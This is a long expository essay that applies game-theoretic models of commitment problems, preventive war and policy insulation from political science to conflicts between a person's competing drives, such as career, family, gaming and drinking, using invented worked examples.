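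Predictable turns also help. With equal turns and a δ of 0.5, β has to be at least 0.75 if a coin toss decides who governs next, but only about 0.67 if the parties strictly alternate. This is because a party that breaks the arrangement under strict alternation knows its rival can retaliate in the next period, whereas under random turns it may escape retaliation for a long time. For drives, this would favour a regular weekly schedule over an irregular one. If a person always has Saturdays free, for example, the family drive has a dependable chance to retaliate after work takes up all of Thursday.

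### Why the rare governor locks its policy in

De Figueiredo then gave each party the option to insulate its policy when it first comes to office, which makes the policy impossible to overturn but less valuable. An American party might do this by writing detailed procedures into law and letting the courts enforce them.

Suppose insulation preserves 80 per cent of a policy's value. Party A, which governs a fifth of the time, then gets 0.8 when only its own policy is in place and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 when both are. It therefore gets at least 0.56 in every period, compared with an average of 0.2 if it leaves its policy exposed. If A also overturns B's policy whenever it governs, it averages 0.61.

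| What the parties do | A, in office a fifth of the time | B, in office the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave each other's policies alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overturn each other's policies | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A insulates, and each overturns what it can | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Both parties would do better in the first row than in the last. If B could promise to leave A's policy alone, A would have no need to insulate it. But once A has left its policy exposed, B gets 0.8 by overturning it and only 0.7 by keeping the promise. A's threat to retaliate does little to deter B because A is rarely able to carry it out.

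The two parties also differ greatly in how much damage to their policies they would accept. A gains from insulating its policy even if this preserves only slightly more than a quarter of the policy's value. Once A has insulated, B would gain from doing the same only if insulation preserved more than 80 per cent, because B would be reducing its policy's value during the four-fifths of the time when it is in control to protect the policy during the remaining fifth.

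Parties that govern equally often may still insulate their policies. If insulation preserved 90 per cent of a policy's value, a party that governed half the time could get 0.77 by insulating and overturning while its rival did neither, compared with 0.7 from reciprocity. Its rival would have the same incentive, and if both acted on it, each would get 0.63. De Figueiredo found that as the parties' chances of governing become more equal, it becomes more likely that both will insulate or that neither will, and less likely that only one will.

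There is some evidence that parties act this way. A line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual parts of a spending bill, can help a party protect its policies if it expects to lose the legislature but keep the governorship. De Figueiredo found support for this explanation in American states. He and Richard Vanden Bergh also found that Democrats who expected their control to be temporary were more likely to pass laws prescribing how state agencies must make decisions. Powell calls this the strongest statistical evidence for his mechanism but doubts how well it applies to places with weak institutions. In a legislature, a few seats can shift nearly all the power because the rules give control to a bare majority. No such rule governs a person's drives, but a change of situation, such as leaving the office for two weeks with family, may shift their influence just as abruptly.

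### Drives that are seldom in charge

If drives resemble de Figueiredo's parties, the drive that seldom governs may have the strongest reason to bind the others. Suppose someone's wish to get fit governs about one week in five, mostly after a bad night or a doctor's appointment. In the other four, the wish for comfort governs and cancels any planned exercise. The wish to get fit can't deter this by retaliating, because it could only cancel a few evenings on the sofa each month. It does better to use its week to pay a year in advance for a 6 a.m. exercise class. The wish for comfort doesn't need to do the same, because it will be back in charge the following week.

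The strictness of a person's rules could therefore be a poor guide to which drive usually controls their behavior, since a very rigid rule may come from a drive that expected to lose power by the following week.

De Figueiredo noticed another disadvantage for weak parties. Only they insulate their policies, which makes those policies work less well, and the poor results may seem to justify keeping them out of office. Something similar could happen with the 6 a.m. exercise class. A flexible plan would have suited the person better, but the wish for comfort would have cancelled it. When the rigid plan fails in February, the person may conclude that exercise isn't for them, although the precautions caused the failure.

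Much depends on whether a party or drive that rarely governs can protect its policies from repeal. In a parliamentary system, where one party controls both the government and the legislature, the next majority can repeal a protective law as easily as the last one passed it. De Figueiredo therefore thought that parliamentary parties have to rely on reciprocity. A person can drop a resolution about as easily as a parliamentary majority can repeal a law. If a drive that governs one week in five can't protect its policies, it may lose.

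The argument also requires a drive that rarely controls behavior to have aims for the periods when other drives are in control. Anger rarely controls most people, but its aims are usually short-term. Someone who angrily sends a resignation letter they can't take back may therefore be acting on ordinary impulse, even though the letter looks like a drive locking in its policy.

### A brief weakness in a dominant drive

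De Figueiredo's parties wait for an election to give them their turn. In the civil wars modelled in Fearon's *Why Some Civil Wars Last Longer* (2004), a government and a rebel group divide control over a region. In most periods the government is strong, and the rebels have to accept whatever share it leaves them. They can start a war when an economic slump or a political crisis temporarily weakens the government.

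A weakened government would offer the region more autonomy to avoid the war, but the rebels know that nothing will stop it from withdrawing the offer once it recovers. As in the alternating example, no peaceful arrangement is stable if the rebels' claim now and the government's discounted claim once it is strong again add up to more than the total available. Fearon's model can produce wars in which neither side has any chance of winning outright and both would prefer some division of control to continued fighting.

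One result is that the more the rebels can earn during a war, for instance from smuggling, the harder it is to make peace. They would still gain from a good enough settlement, but the government would have to offer them more, and the more it gave away, the more tempted it would be to take it back.

This resembles a normally dominant drive that is weak for a while. Suppose a person whose career drive has dominated for fifteen years collapses from overwork and is signed off for three months. Their employer offers a four-day week, which would satisfy the family drive if it lasted, but the person has recovered from exhaustion before and was working weekends again by the spring. The family drive therefore has a reason to get them to resign while they are still ill, even if a lasting four-day week would have been better for both drives. The resignation may also be the bad judgement of an exhausted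 person.

Fearon offered his commitment explanation as a conjecture. He estimated that civil wars over land or natural resources between a minority in an outlying region and the state or its settlers last a median of about 23 years, compared with about 6 for other civil wars. In the conflicts over land, both sides know that settlers will soon press the government to break any deal. The pattern is consistent with the model but does not show that the model is right, and it provides no evidence about drives.

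### Regimes that keep replacing each other

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a rich elite and a poor majority competing for control of a country. A coup or revolution destroys part of that period's income, so overthrowing whichever group is in power costs less in a recession, when there is less income to destroy.

When the poor are in power during a recession, they can cut taxes to placate the rich. But they will raise taxes again once the recession ends, because the rich will then have too much to lose from a coup to threaten one. The rich foresee this and may stage a coup during the recession, while they have less to lose. If the rich are in power when the next recession comes, the poor can threaten a revolution, and the rich may give them the vote to avoid it. A country can go back and forth between democracy and dictatorship in this way, especially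 if it is very unequal.

A person with a similar pattern would repeatedly replace one whole way of living with another. Someone might live strictly for two years, with early nights, no alcohol and a budget, and then drop all of it when they move house. Two years later, a divorce or a new job disrupts their life again, and the strict rules return. These events break up the person's routines without favouring either way of living, which makes the routines easier to replace just then. A promise by the strict drive to allow more fun would be hard to rely on, because once life settles down, overturning the routines will again be too difficult to be a credible threat.

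If the result about unequal countries extends to drives, such swings should be most common when the two drives favour very different lives. Their timing should also differ from Fearon's pattern. In his, a waiting drive should act only when its dominant rival weakens, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's, drives should displace each other in either direction at moments of general disruption.

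## When feeding or starving a drive changes its later strength

A drive can grow because the person gives in to it, whereas in the cases so far influence shifted for outside reasons, such as ageing or a firm's schedule of postings. Suppose someone has four free hours each evening and spends 30 per cent of them on an online game. The more they play, the better they get and the more friends they make in the game, so playing increases the influence of the drive to play. The drive for everything else, such as exercise and seeing people, therefore has reason to resist an extra half-hour of play both because it loses that time and because the drive to play would have more influence later.

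States have the same problem when they bargain over territory, because land that one side concedes can later support the other side's army. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) asks whether this leads to war. Fearon and Powell wrote about territory, so applying their results to habits is an extension. The habits and figures below are invented.

### Giving way a little at a time

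In Fearon's model, state 1 holds a share x of the territory. In each period it chooses a share to take, and state 2 either accepts or starts a war that eliminates one of them. State 1's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the share it held in the previous period, because it needs time to turn new land into military strength.

State 1 can't promise to stop after the first concession, which gives state 2 a reason to fight over it. Fearon proved that war still never happens if p(x) is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in territory makes only a tiny difference to the odds. (The proof also assumes that the territory is finely divisible and that neither state likes gambling.) Conceding gives state 2 another period of peace on its remaining land but leaves it weaker afterwards. If p(x) is continuous, state 1 can always find a demand that state 2 is just willing to accept, and it prefers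 making that demand to fighting because war is costly. The result is a long series of small concessions, which Fearon calls "salami tactics", a phrase he takes from Schelling.

If p(x) = x, state 1 gains a slice of

c(1 − δ)²

in each period, where c is state 2's one-off cost of fighting. For the online game, suppose that a fight would cost the other drive two years of contested time and that δ is 0.95. The slice is then 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 a year. Playing time would grow by just over a minute an evening each year, and the game would need 140 years to fill the whole evening. At a δ of 0.8, the slice is 0.08, and the game fills the evening after nine years.

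If playing had no effect on later influence, the gaming drive could take an extra c(1 − δ), or 24 minutes an evening, in the first year, but nothing more after that. When playing strengthens the drive, the yearly slices take twenty years to add up to the same amount. So a patient drive gives way much more slowly if it foresees that indulging its rival will make the rival stronger.

### How much influence a concession brings

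Fearon found that the long-run outcome depends on how strongly extra territory affects the odds. In one version of his model, p(x) is a straight line with slope b, and equal shares give equal chances. The table applies this version to the game, with δ at 0.95 and the same cost of fighting.

| Rise in p for each extra point of playing time | Game starts with 30% of the evening | Game starts with 50% of the evening |
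|---|---|---|
| Half a point | Rises towards 70% | Rises towards 70% |
| One point | Takes the whole evening after 140 years | Takes the whole evening after 100 years |
| Two points | Falls to 10% within about 20 years | Takes the whole evening after about 50 years |

In the first row, a drive that gives up time keeps much of its influence. If gaming already took 80 per cent of the evening, the other drive would still have a 0.35 chance of winning a fight. That drive would do better to fight than to accept the remaining 20 per cent, so the gaming drive would have to give some time back.

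In the last row, the game's starting share of the evening determines the outcome. A game that starts with half the evening keeps growing, because each gain makes its next demand harder to resist. A game that starts with 30 per cent has only a 0.1 chance of winning a fight, so it loses time, which weakens it further. It keeps 10 per cent because the other drive would lose more by eliminating it than it would gain from the extra time. Similarly, many people have a minor vice that neither they nor anyone else thinks is worth the effort of eliminating.

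Fearon showed that the patterns in the first and last rows mostly hold under other bargaining rules. The pattern in the middle row depends heavily on the gaming drive making the demands. That assumption may be realistic for an activity already under way, since a person who is playing at ten o'clock will keep playing unless something stops them.

### A point of no return

War becomes possible in Fearon's model if p(x) jumps, so that a small transfer of territory sharply changes a state's chance of winning a war. For example, a state that gives up even a small mountain pass may lose most of its ability to defend the rest of its land. Its rival would like to promise not to exploit this, but the promise isn't credible. War then follows if the states are patient enough and the rival would rather fight than keep its present share.

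In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to war. Powell objected that this depends on treating the damage from war as a one-off loss, which matters little to very patient states. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits in every period, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d), the same threshold as in the one-step test (again about 0.11 when d is 0.1). Small jumps are probably common, because rivers and hills can create them, so Powell's correction removes many of the cases in which Fearon's model predicts war.

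A drinking habit might have such a jump, unlike the online game. Suppose a person drinks on two evenings a week, and any more would make them physically dependent on alcohol. The drinking drive's chance of winning a fight is 0.4 at two evenings and 0.6 beyond that. If d is 0.1, fighting would get the drive 36 per cent of the evenings on average. It has only 29 per cent now, so it presses for more.

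The drive for sobriety can secure 10.8 units by fighting, out of the 20 available when δ is 0.95. If it gives way, it gets at most about 9.5, even if the drinking drive later leaves it everything saved by not fighting. So it does better to fight, perhaps by getting the person to cut off every friend they drink with. If dependence raised the drinking drive's chance of winning only to 0.5, the sobriety drive could get up to 11.2 by giving way, and the two could settle.

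If two evenings satisfied the drinking drive, it would have no reason to press for more, and the point of no return would never cause a fight. Fearon found more generally that jumps cause war when one state is moderately stronger than the other. If the states are roughly equal, neither is dissatisfied enough to fight, and if one is much weaker, it has too little chance of winning.

Powell's threshold also assumes that the side making concessions sets the terms and so keeps the gains from avoiding a fight. If the dissatisfied side sets the terms, even a small jump can cause a fight. In the drinking example, a jump of just over 0.01 would be enough. A craving that leaves as little as possible for its rivals would therefore be dangerous near even a minor point of no return.

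The jump may exist only in someone's mind. Fearon credits the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner with suggesting that people don't think in smooth probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they gave up any more. A former smoker who is sure one cigarette will lead back to a pack a day has reason to resist it hard, even if the belief is false. In Ainslie's account, each lapse sets a precedent, so believing this may also help make it true.

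### When one drive can see another growing

A rising side can sometimes choose whether to grow. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs about this choice. They accept that a large, rapid shift caused by outside economic growth is enough to cause preventive war, but think such shifts are rare. In their account, most large, rapid shifts come from military investment. A rival that can see the investment will attack before it makes the state stronger. A state that foresees this doesn't invest, so peace holds.

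War then requires uncertainty. A state that can hide its investment may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that isn't arming.

A small calculation, which isn't theirs, shows how this last result can arise between drives. Suppose the declining drive would lose 10 units from a rival's hidden growth and 2 from suppressing the rival, and suppression always works. If the rival always grew, the declining drive would always suppress it, and growing would be pointless. If the rival never grew, suppression would stop, and hidden growth would be worthwhile again. The declining drive does equally well either way when there is a one-in-five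 chance that the rival is growing, because its expected loss from not suppressing is then 2, the same as its loss from suppressing. Four out of five acts of suppression therefore hit a rival that wasn't growing. If suppression worked only half the time, the figure would be three out of five.

Something like this could happen to a person who has stopped drinking and starts to enjoy alcohol-free beer. They can't tell whether it satisfies the old habit or sustains it, so they forbid themselves both the beer and the weekly pub quiz where they drank it. They may lose a harmless pleasure and a regular evening with friends.

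Whether one drive's growth is visible to another depends on what the person notices. A phone can record hours spent on games, and a bank statement can show spending on alcohol. But these records don't measure a habit's influence, which may become apparent only when the person tries to stop. A drive can also grow in situations where its rival is rarely active. Someone who drinks only on business trips may find out how strong the habit has become when they keep drinking after the trips end.

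Even visible growth may not produce the peace that Debs and Monteiro describe, because that peace depends on the rising drive responding to the threat of suppression. A government can cancel a weapons programme when it expects an attack, but the urge to play one more game probably doesn't weaken because the person might delete their account in the spring. It could weaken through experience if long sessions had repeatedly led to a month without the game. Without that experience, the other drive can see which urge to suppress, but the threat of suppression doesn't keep that urge from growing.

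### Limiting growth instead of promising restraint

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength. In most models of preventive war, states bargain only over benefits such as territory, but in Chadefaux's model they also bargain over military resources. Each offer specifies a state's territory now and its share of military resources in the next period. That share determines the state's chance of winning a later war.

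In this two-period model, war never happens, however large the shift would otherwise have been. The states can always leave the distribution of resources unchanged and divide the territory according to their present chances of winning. Neither state then becomes strong enough to demand a different division, and both avoid the costs of war.

Chadefaux gives historical examples of such restraint. The eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul kept the navy he was rebuilding at two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks much of this restraint leaves no trace, because states don't build what would alarm their neighbours. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test, since a state that doesn't build weapons may just not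 want them.

The argument implies that a rising drive can accept a limit on its own growth instead of promising to share later. In the running example, the family drive's chance of winning was going to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, perhaps because the person planned to move in with a partner, and its promise to share afterwards would not have been credible.

Now suppose the person and their partner sign leases on separate flats near each other, which keeps the family drive's chance at 0.4. The career drive gets all of the contested time this year and 62 per cent of it in later years. This arrangement is worth 12.78 to the career drive and 7.22 to the family drive, whereas fighting this year would give them 12.6 and 5.4. The family drive also has no reason to break the arrangement next year, because it would get 7.6 by keeping it and only 7.2 by fighting.

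The person could also offset the growth instead of slowing it. If they moved in with the partner but kept a professional licence and a few clients, the career drive would gain some influence too.

A limit helps only if it takes effect before the rising drive grows. A resolution to go on living apart is just another promise about later restraint. But even a limit that the person can break has an advantage over a promise to share. If they start spending every night at the partner's flat, this will become obvious while the family drive has grown only slightly and the career drive is still strong enough to respond. This safeguard works only if growth is gradual and visible, so it would not help after an unplanned pregnancy.

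### Where limits on growth fail

Some sources of strength can't change hands. Chadefaux's examples include morale, training and experience, and a person likewise can't hand back their skill at a game or their memory of being drunk. His reply is that such things produce power mainly in combination with material resources. He suggests that power might take the form

MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ

where M stands for material resources and I for immaterial ones. If a is one half and I becomes four times as large, cutting M to a quarter leaves power unchanged. A person may be unable to reduce a craving, but they can keep less alcohol in the house. But the reply is less convincing for cravings that need few resources, such as the urge to check the news.

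Capabilities may also change only in large steps, as when a state acquires its first nuclear weapon. The rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to prevent war and one so large that the rising state becomes the vulnerable side.

Drives face a more serious difficulty when benefits themselves bring power, as the evenings with the game do. Chadefaux found that Fearon's peaceful result can then fail if the two sides differ in patience, even without a jump in power. In a two-round example with invented numbers, the drive for sobriety has 70 per cent of the evenings and a 0.6 chance of winning a fight. Each drive loses 0.05 of one round's evenings by fighting. If the drinking drive's share grows from 30 to 35 per cent, its chance of winning rises steeply but smoothly from 0.4 to 0.6.

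If both drives value the second round as much as the first, offering the drinking drive 32 per cent is enough to prevent a fight, because the extra influence will bring it more evenings later. But a drinking drive that cares only about the first round ignores this benefit and demands 35 per cent now. The drive for sobriety would then get 1.10 over the two rounds by agreeing and 1.15 by fighting, so it fights.

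Chadefaux considers the combination of a patient declining side and an impatient rising side the most dangerous. On Ainslie's account, we should expect this combination when a short-range motive, such as a craving, grows at the expense of a long-range one. The career and family drives are less exposed to this danger because neither is short-range.

Third parties can also prevent a deal. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against the others, and the more neighbours it has, the more it loses. Chadefaux shows this in a simple three-state model without alliances, in which a state may prefer war with one neighbour to weakness against another. The same problem can arise within a person, who usually has more than two drives. If living apart from the partner frees several evenings a week, a taste for going out may fill them, and the family drive may lose more to that taste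 than it would have lost to the career drive.

Chadefaux also points to domestic politics. Leaders may value weapons for prestige, and a new leader may abandon the cuts a predecessor accepted. Something similar could upset the arrangement over the flats. If a parent dies and the person can't bear to be alone at night, they may give up the second flat within a week, for reasons unrelated to career or children, and the family drive will start growing again.

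## Choosing between suppression, restraint and a credible deal

When the family drive's influence is about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7, its claim and the career drive's add up to 24.57 units of contested time, but only 20 are available. Peace is possible if something removes the extra 4.57 units. Suppression leaves them in place, and the career drive fights before the family drive can press its claim.

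| Option | What it changes in the test | Main cost | How long it has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the rising drive | Nothing, since this is the fight the test predicts | A tenth of the contested time | At least three years in the running example |
| Leave a handicap in place | The value of everything the drives could win | Whatever the handicap destroys | Until the shift is over |
| Slow the rising drive's growth | The rising drive's later influence, p | Some time and goodwill every year | As long as the drive could still grow |
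| Put an asset at stake | The rising drive's later lock-in payoff | The asset, if the drive breaks the deal | As long as the deal |
| Guarantee a minimum share | How much the rising drive could win later | Freedom to change plans | As long as the deal |

In the model, a loss to either drive counts as a loss, but a person doesn't have to see it that way. If the rising drive is an addiction, they may be right to suppress it even when the two drives could make a deal. If the drives are for career and family, most people would want both to get something, so for them suppression is the last option to consider.

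### Ainslie's tactics

Ainslie's account of how one motive forestalls another concerns temporary changes of preference, so applying his tactics to a lasting shift in influence is an extension.

Outside commitment changes what the person will be able or willing to do later. They might take a drug that spoils an appetite, hand their savings to a money manager or make a promise to a friend. Ainslie points out that such commitments are often unavailable, too costly or too restrictive. But they are the only tactics on his list that seem likely to hold back a growing family drive for three years. The postings abroad are commitments of this kind.

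A person can also keep their attention off the temptation, which Ainslie compares to holding one's breath. This works against brief urges such as panic, but an addict has to hold out for hours or days and will reconsider in that time. Someone who mutes a friend's baby photos may avoid a pang that afternoon, but they can hardly avoid the subject of children for years.

Stopping an emotion early has a similar limit. Ainslie quotes Darwin's remark that giving way to violent gestures increases a person's rage. By the same logic, someone who changes the subject whenever they start to feel broody may never feel it strongly enough to mention it to their partner, but they will have to do this every time the feeling returns.

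Personal rules last longer because they group many choices into one. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.5 per day, and can have a reward of 10 today or 14 tomorrow. Today's reward is worth 10 and tomorrow's is worth 14 / 1.5, or about 9.3, so they take the 10. If they face the same choice once a week for five weeks and must decide all five now, the smaller rewards are worth 15.0 in total and the larger ones 15.9, so they choose to wait. Under exponential discounting, grouping the choices would make no difference.

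Ainslie cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose the larger, later sum substantially more often when they had to make five weeks' choices at once. In daily life nobody forces people to do this, so the fear of setting a bad precedent has to link their separate choices into a series.

A rule of this kind should work better against a recurring temptation than against a rival drive that has become permanently stronger. Someone on a diet will still want to be thin next month. But if the person choosing between career and family cares less about promotion each year, they will gain less and less from following a rule that puts work first.

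### How rules become compulsive

Rules have costs of their own. Ainslie (1999), in *The Dangers of Willpower*, lists four side effects.

- The person judges each choice by the precedent it sets and loses sight of what the choice itself offers.
- A lapse does more damage than it otherwise would and can turn into a permanent failure.
- The person has a motive to distort what they perceive.
- The rule may not serve the person's longest-range interest.

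The first effect is worst where there is no obvious line. A person giving up heroin can distinguish some from none, but a person trying not to overeat has to judge every meal afresh. An explicit rule leaves less room for excuses, but Ainslie thinks it also makes compulsion more likely. A career drive protected by the rule "never leave before seven" might therefore keep the person at their desk on evenings when they have no work to do.

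The second effect depends on how much the person has staked on the rule. Someone who treats every cigarette as a test of their character may give up trying to quit after a single lapse, while someone who is only trying to cut down can have a bad week without much harm. Ainslie cites indirect evidence from a computer game in which people thought they were playing with a partner. The partner's apparent defection reduced cooperation more, and for longer, than later cooperation restored it. Because the game tested cooperation with a supposed partner, it only suggests how one person's lapses might add up.

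Ainslie also suspects a link between reliance on willpower and dissociation, in which a person's values and sometimes their memories change so much that they seem to become someone else. He cites a study in which 39 of 100 patients treated for substance abuse also had a dissociative disorder. He concedes that such figures show a relationship but don't explain it.

Internal Family Systems therapy, which family therapist Richard Schwartz began developing in the 1980s, gives a different account of how one part of a person keeps another out of awareness. "Exiles" are parts that carry painful feelings or memories. "Managers" try to keep those feelings from surfacing, for instance through overwork or constant self-criticism, and "firefighters" react when the feelings break through, perhaps with a drinking binge. A manager acts in advance, as a declining drive does in preventive suppression. But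 it is said to fear that an exile will overwhelm the person, and the account doesn't require the exile to be growing stronger.

This is a clinical model built on what clients report, and no one has measured the parts as mechanisms. Its treatment is still relevant because it is closer to offering a protective part a guarantee than to overpowering it. The therapist asks what the part fears would happen if it stopped, and seeks its agreement before approaching an exile.

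### Leaving a handicap in place

Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, asked why rival states keep trade barriers that make both poorer. They showed that a barrier can stop a declining state from starting a preventive trade war, because it reduces what the winner would get.

In the model, the rising state controls the barrier and can permanently remove it at any time. If the declining state fights while the barrier is up, the barrier stays and the winner takes over a smaller market. If the declining state waits, its chance of winning falls and it no longer has a reason to fight. The rising state then removes the barrier, which was needed only until power shifted.

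Suppose the barrier leaves a fraction h of the market's value, a war costs the declining state c, and its chance of winning falls from q₁ to q₂. The declining state can accept peace if

h + δ[q₂ / (1 − δ) − c] ≥ q₁h / (1 − δ) − c

The left side is all of this period's reduced market plus what the state could get by fighting later over the full market, and the right side is what it gets by fighting now. The rising state must also prefer this peace to removing the barrier and fighting over the full market.

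To extend the model to drives, suppose the person has a bad back that makes both long hours and lifting small children difficult. An operation would cure it, but they would miss the chance to have it if they went abroad. If the family drive gets them to postpone the operation until they have moved in with their partner, the postings abroad become less attractive until then.

In the running example, the career drive's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If each drive loses one year of contested time in a fight, h has to be below about 0.44, so the bad back would have to destroy more than half of what either drive could win. If the career drive's chance fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, a loss of about 12 per cent would be enough. A handicap therefore looks more useful against small shifts.

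Liu and Wen apply their model to trade between the United States and China. China was already gaining on the United States between 1972 and 2001, but high trade barriers limited the stakes and the two countries mostly cooperated. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, barriers fell and trade grew rapidly, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. This history fits the model, but Liu and Wen also attribute the earlier peace to the Cold War, a slower shift in power and American hopes that China would become democratic, so it is hard to tell how much the barriers contributed.

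### Slowing the rival's growth

Liu and Wen contrast their trade barrier with "hassling", a term from a 2021 paper by Schram for low-level conflict that a declining state uses to slow its rival's rise. Hassling reduces the power shift, whereas a trade barrier makes the prize smaller without changing the shift.

The career drive might hassle the family drive by getting the person to cancel weekends with their partner. Suppose this keeps the family drive's influence at 0.4. The two claims then add up to 12.6 + 0.95 × 7.2 = 19.44 units, which leaves 0.56 of the 20 units for the damage from hassling. Hassling can therefore replace a fight only if it destroys less than 3 per cent of the contested time, or about ten days' worth a year. If the partner got tired of the cancellations and left, the loss would be far larger.

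If the family drive instead agrees to limit its own growth, as in Chadefaux's model, there is no struggle and none of the losses it would cause. The person who rents a flat near their partner's can still spend every weekend at the partner's flat.

Having to guard against a rival every year can also make a single fight look better. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower expected to be able to deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting destroys less than the two together spend on guarding against each other. With d at 0.1, two very patient drives would reach this point once their precautions took up more than a tenth of the contested time, even if neither drive was growing.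 A person who spends every Sunday evening arguing with themselves about the week ahead could be close to it.

### Making a promise enforceable

Powell explains why a promise fails but doesn't work out what an enforcer, a stake or a guarantee would do, so the calculations here adapt the inequality. Without any of them, peace fails when the two drives' claims add up to more than the total:

M_D(t) + δM_R(t+1) > B

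Suppose the family drive promises the career drive 61 per cent of the contested time from next year on, and an outsider such as the person's employer tries to enforce the promise. If the employer can only restore the agreed division, the family drive won't be deterred, because a failed attempt to take more leaves it no worse off. To deter it, the employer would have to restore the division every time or impose a penalty.

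A penalty can come from an asset put at stake. If the family drive forfeits something worth F to it when it breaks the promise, peace fails only if

M_D(t) + δ[M_R(t+1) − F] > B

In the example, F has to be at least the 4.8 units calculated earlier. The asset also has to matter to the family drive. For instance, a friend could hold the deposit on a family house and give it away if the person broke the deal. A threat to the person's professional reputation would punish the career drive instead. If the friend would give the deposit away only half the time, it would have to be worth 9.6 units, almost half of everything the drives are dividing.

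A guaranteed minimum share works by limiting what the family drive could win. Suppose that from next year on, the career drive keeps a fraction g of the contested time even if it loses a fight. The family drive can then fight over only the rest, and peace fails if

M_D(t) + (1 − g)δM_R(t+1) > B

In the example, peace is possible once g reaches about 0.38. The person might set up a practice with a colleague who will hold them to two long days a week. If those days take up two fifths of the contested time, g is 0.4.

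| | No guarantee | 40 per cent guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Career drive's claim this year | 12.60 | 12.60 |
| Family drive's claim next year, discounted | 11.97 | 7.18 |
| Sum, against 20 available | 24.57 | 19.78 |

The career drive could now have all of this year's contested time and 62 per cent of every later year's. That is worth 12.78 to it, more than it would get by fighting. Next year, the family drive would get 7.60 by keeping to the arrangement and 7.56 by fighting, so it has no reason to break the arrangement. Both margins are thin. If the family drive later insisted on keeping everything the two save by not fighting, the guarantee would have to cover about 47 per cent.

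Even so, this guarantee is smaller than the 61 per cent that a fixed division would have to reserve for the career drive. It can be smaller because the drive would still have some influence over the remaining time.

The guarantee must also end if the career drive starts the fight. The arrangement with the colleague ends in that case, because the person can't run the practice from abroad. Otherwise, the career drive could fight now and still keep its protected share, which would make fighting safer for it. The two claims would then exceed 20 units unless the guarantee covered more than nine tenths of the later time.

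Leaving the practice has to be expensive too, or the family drive could get the person to quit. This is the main drawback of a guarantee, because the person would still be bound to the two long days if a child fell ill. Guarantees may also work less well than the arithmetic suggests, as binding offers did in Abbink and colleagues' laboratory game.

### When a conflict with outsiders protects a drive

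The harm considered so far comes from the drives fighting each other. A drive can also harm the whole person by starting a conflict with someone else. In Powell's account of a state with two factions, the faction in power decides whether to accept a settlement with another country or go to war. It may choose a war that is bad for its own country because victory would help it stay in power.

Let λ be the minimum share of the state's resources that whichever faction holds power must leave the other. The ruling faction keeps power with probability r after a settlement, and with probability r′ if the state fights and wins. If the state loses, both factions get nothing. Writing w for the state's chance of winning, no settlement can satisfy both the ruling faction and the other country if

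w(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ) > d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ]

The left side is what the ruling faction gains from being more secure after a victory, and the right side is its share of what war destroys. War can't help the ruling faction in this way if winning doesn't make it more secure, or if both factions get half the resources whoever rules.

Suppose, as an extension to drives, that a person and a former business partner are disputing who owns a client list. The person's career drive is in charge. A settlement would end the crisis, and the career drive would then have only a 30 per cent chance of staying in charge. A successful lawsuit would raise this to 80 per cent. The person has an even chance of winning, and the lawsuit would destroy a tenth of the list's value. The drive that isn't in charge gets a fifth of whatever the person has.

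Suing is worth 45 per cent of the list to the person on average, so they would do better to accept half. But the career drive would need a settlement of at least 80 per cent, and the former partner would concede at most 55, so the career drive gets the person to sue. It would do so even if winning raised its chance of staying in charge to only about 45 per cent.

If the drive that isn't in charge always got two fifths instead of one fifth, a settlement would just become possible. A minimum share can protect the whole person as well as the weaker drive, because it gives the dominant drive less reason to create emergencies.

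### How fighting might make agreement possible

If drives fight because no promise is credible, it isn't clear how they could stop before one is completely defeated. Yet states often stop fighting before that point. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended without total military victory. They argue that an explanation of war should also show how fighting removes the war's cause.

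In one model, two sides fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. A side that attacks while the other keeps the peace can't collapse in that battle, so both are tempted to break any settlement with a surprise attack. Each battle uses up resources, and eventually so little is left to win that a surprise attack is no longer worth the risk of more fighting.

In the worked example, each side starts with 30 units and they dispute a prize of 12, for a total of 72. They fight 12 battles, each losing 1 unit per battle, and then make peace with 48 units left. If they split these equally, each gets 24, which is less than the 30 it could have kept by giving up the prize at the start.

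Much of this fighting happens because both sides want peace. After five battles, a threat to fight to the end would deter a surprise attack. But both sides know they would settle at the next opportunity, so neither believes the threat, and they fight seven more battles. If they miss the chance to settle after the twelfth battle, the next chance comes only after another seven battles.

The example also makes a negotiated ending look more likely than it is. Each battle has an 18 per cent chance of causing one side to collapse, so both sides survive all 12 battles only about 9 per cent of the time, and otherwise the war ends in a collapse.

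Leventoğlu and Slantchev think their result has implications for other kinds of power shift, but they modelled the advantage of a surprise attack, not a lasting rise in influence. Whether fighting could make agreement possible again between the career and family drives depends on whether each fight destroys a fixed share or a fixed amount. If each fight destroys a tenth of whatever remains, the drives' claims shrink in proportion to the total and still add up to more than it. If each fight destroys two units, it takes a larger share as the total shrinks. Peace becomes possible once the total falls from 20 units to about 7.5, which would take seven fights. By then the family drive would probably have stopped gaining influence, so the career drive would have lost its preventive motive anyway.

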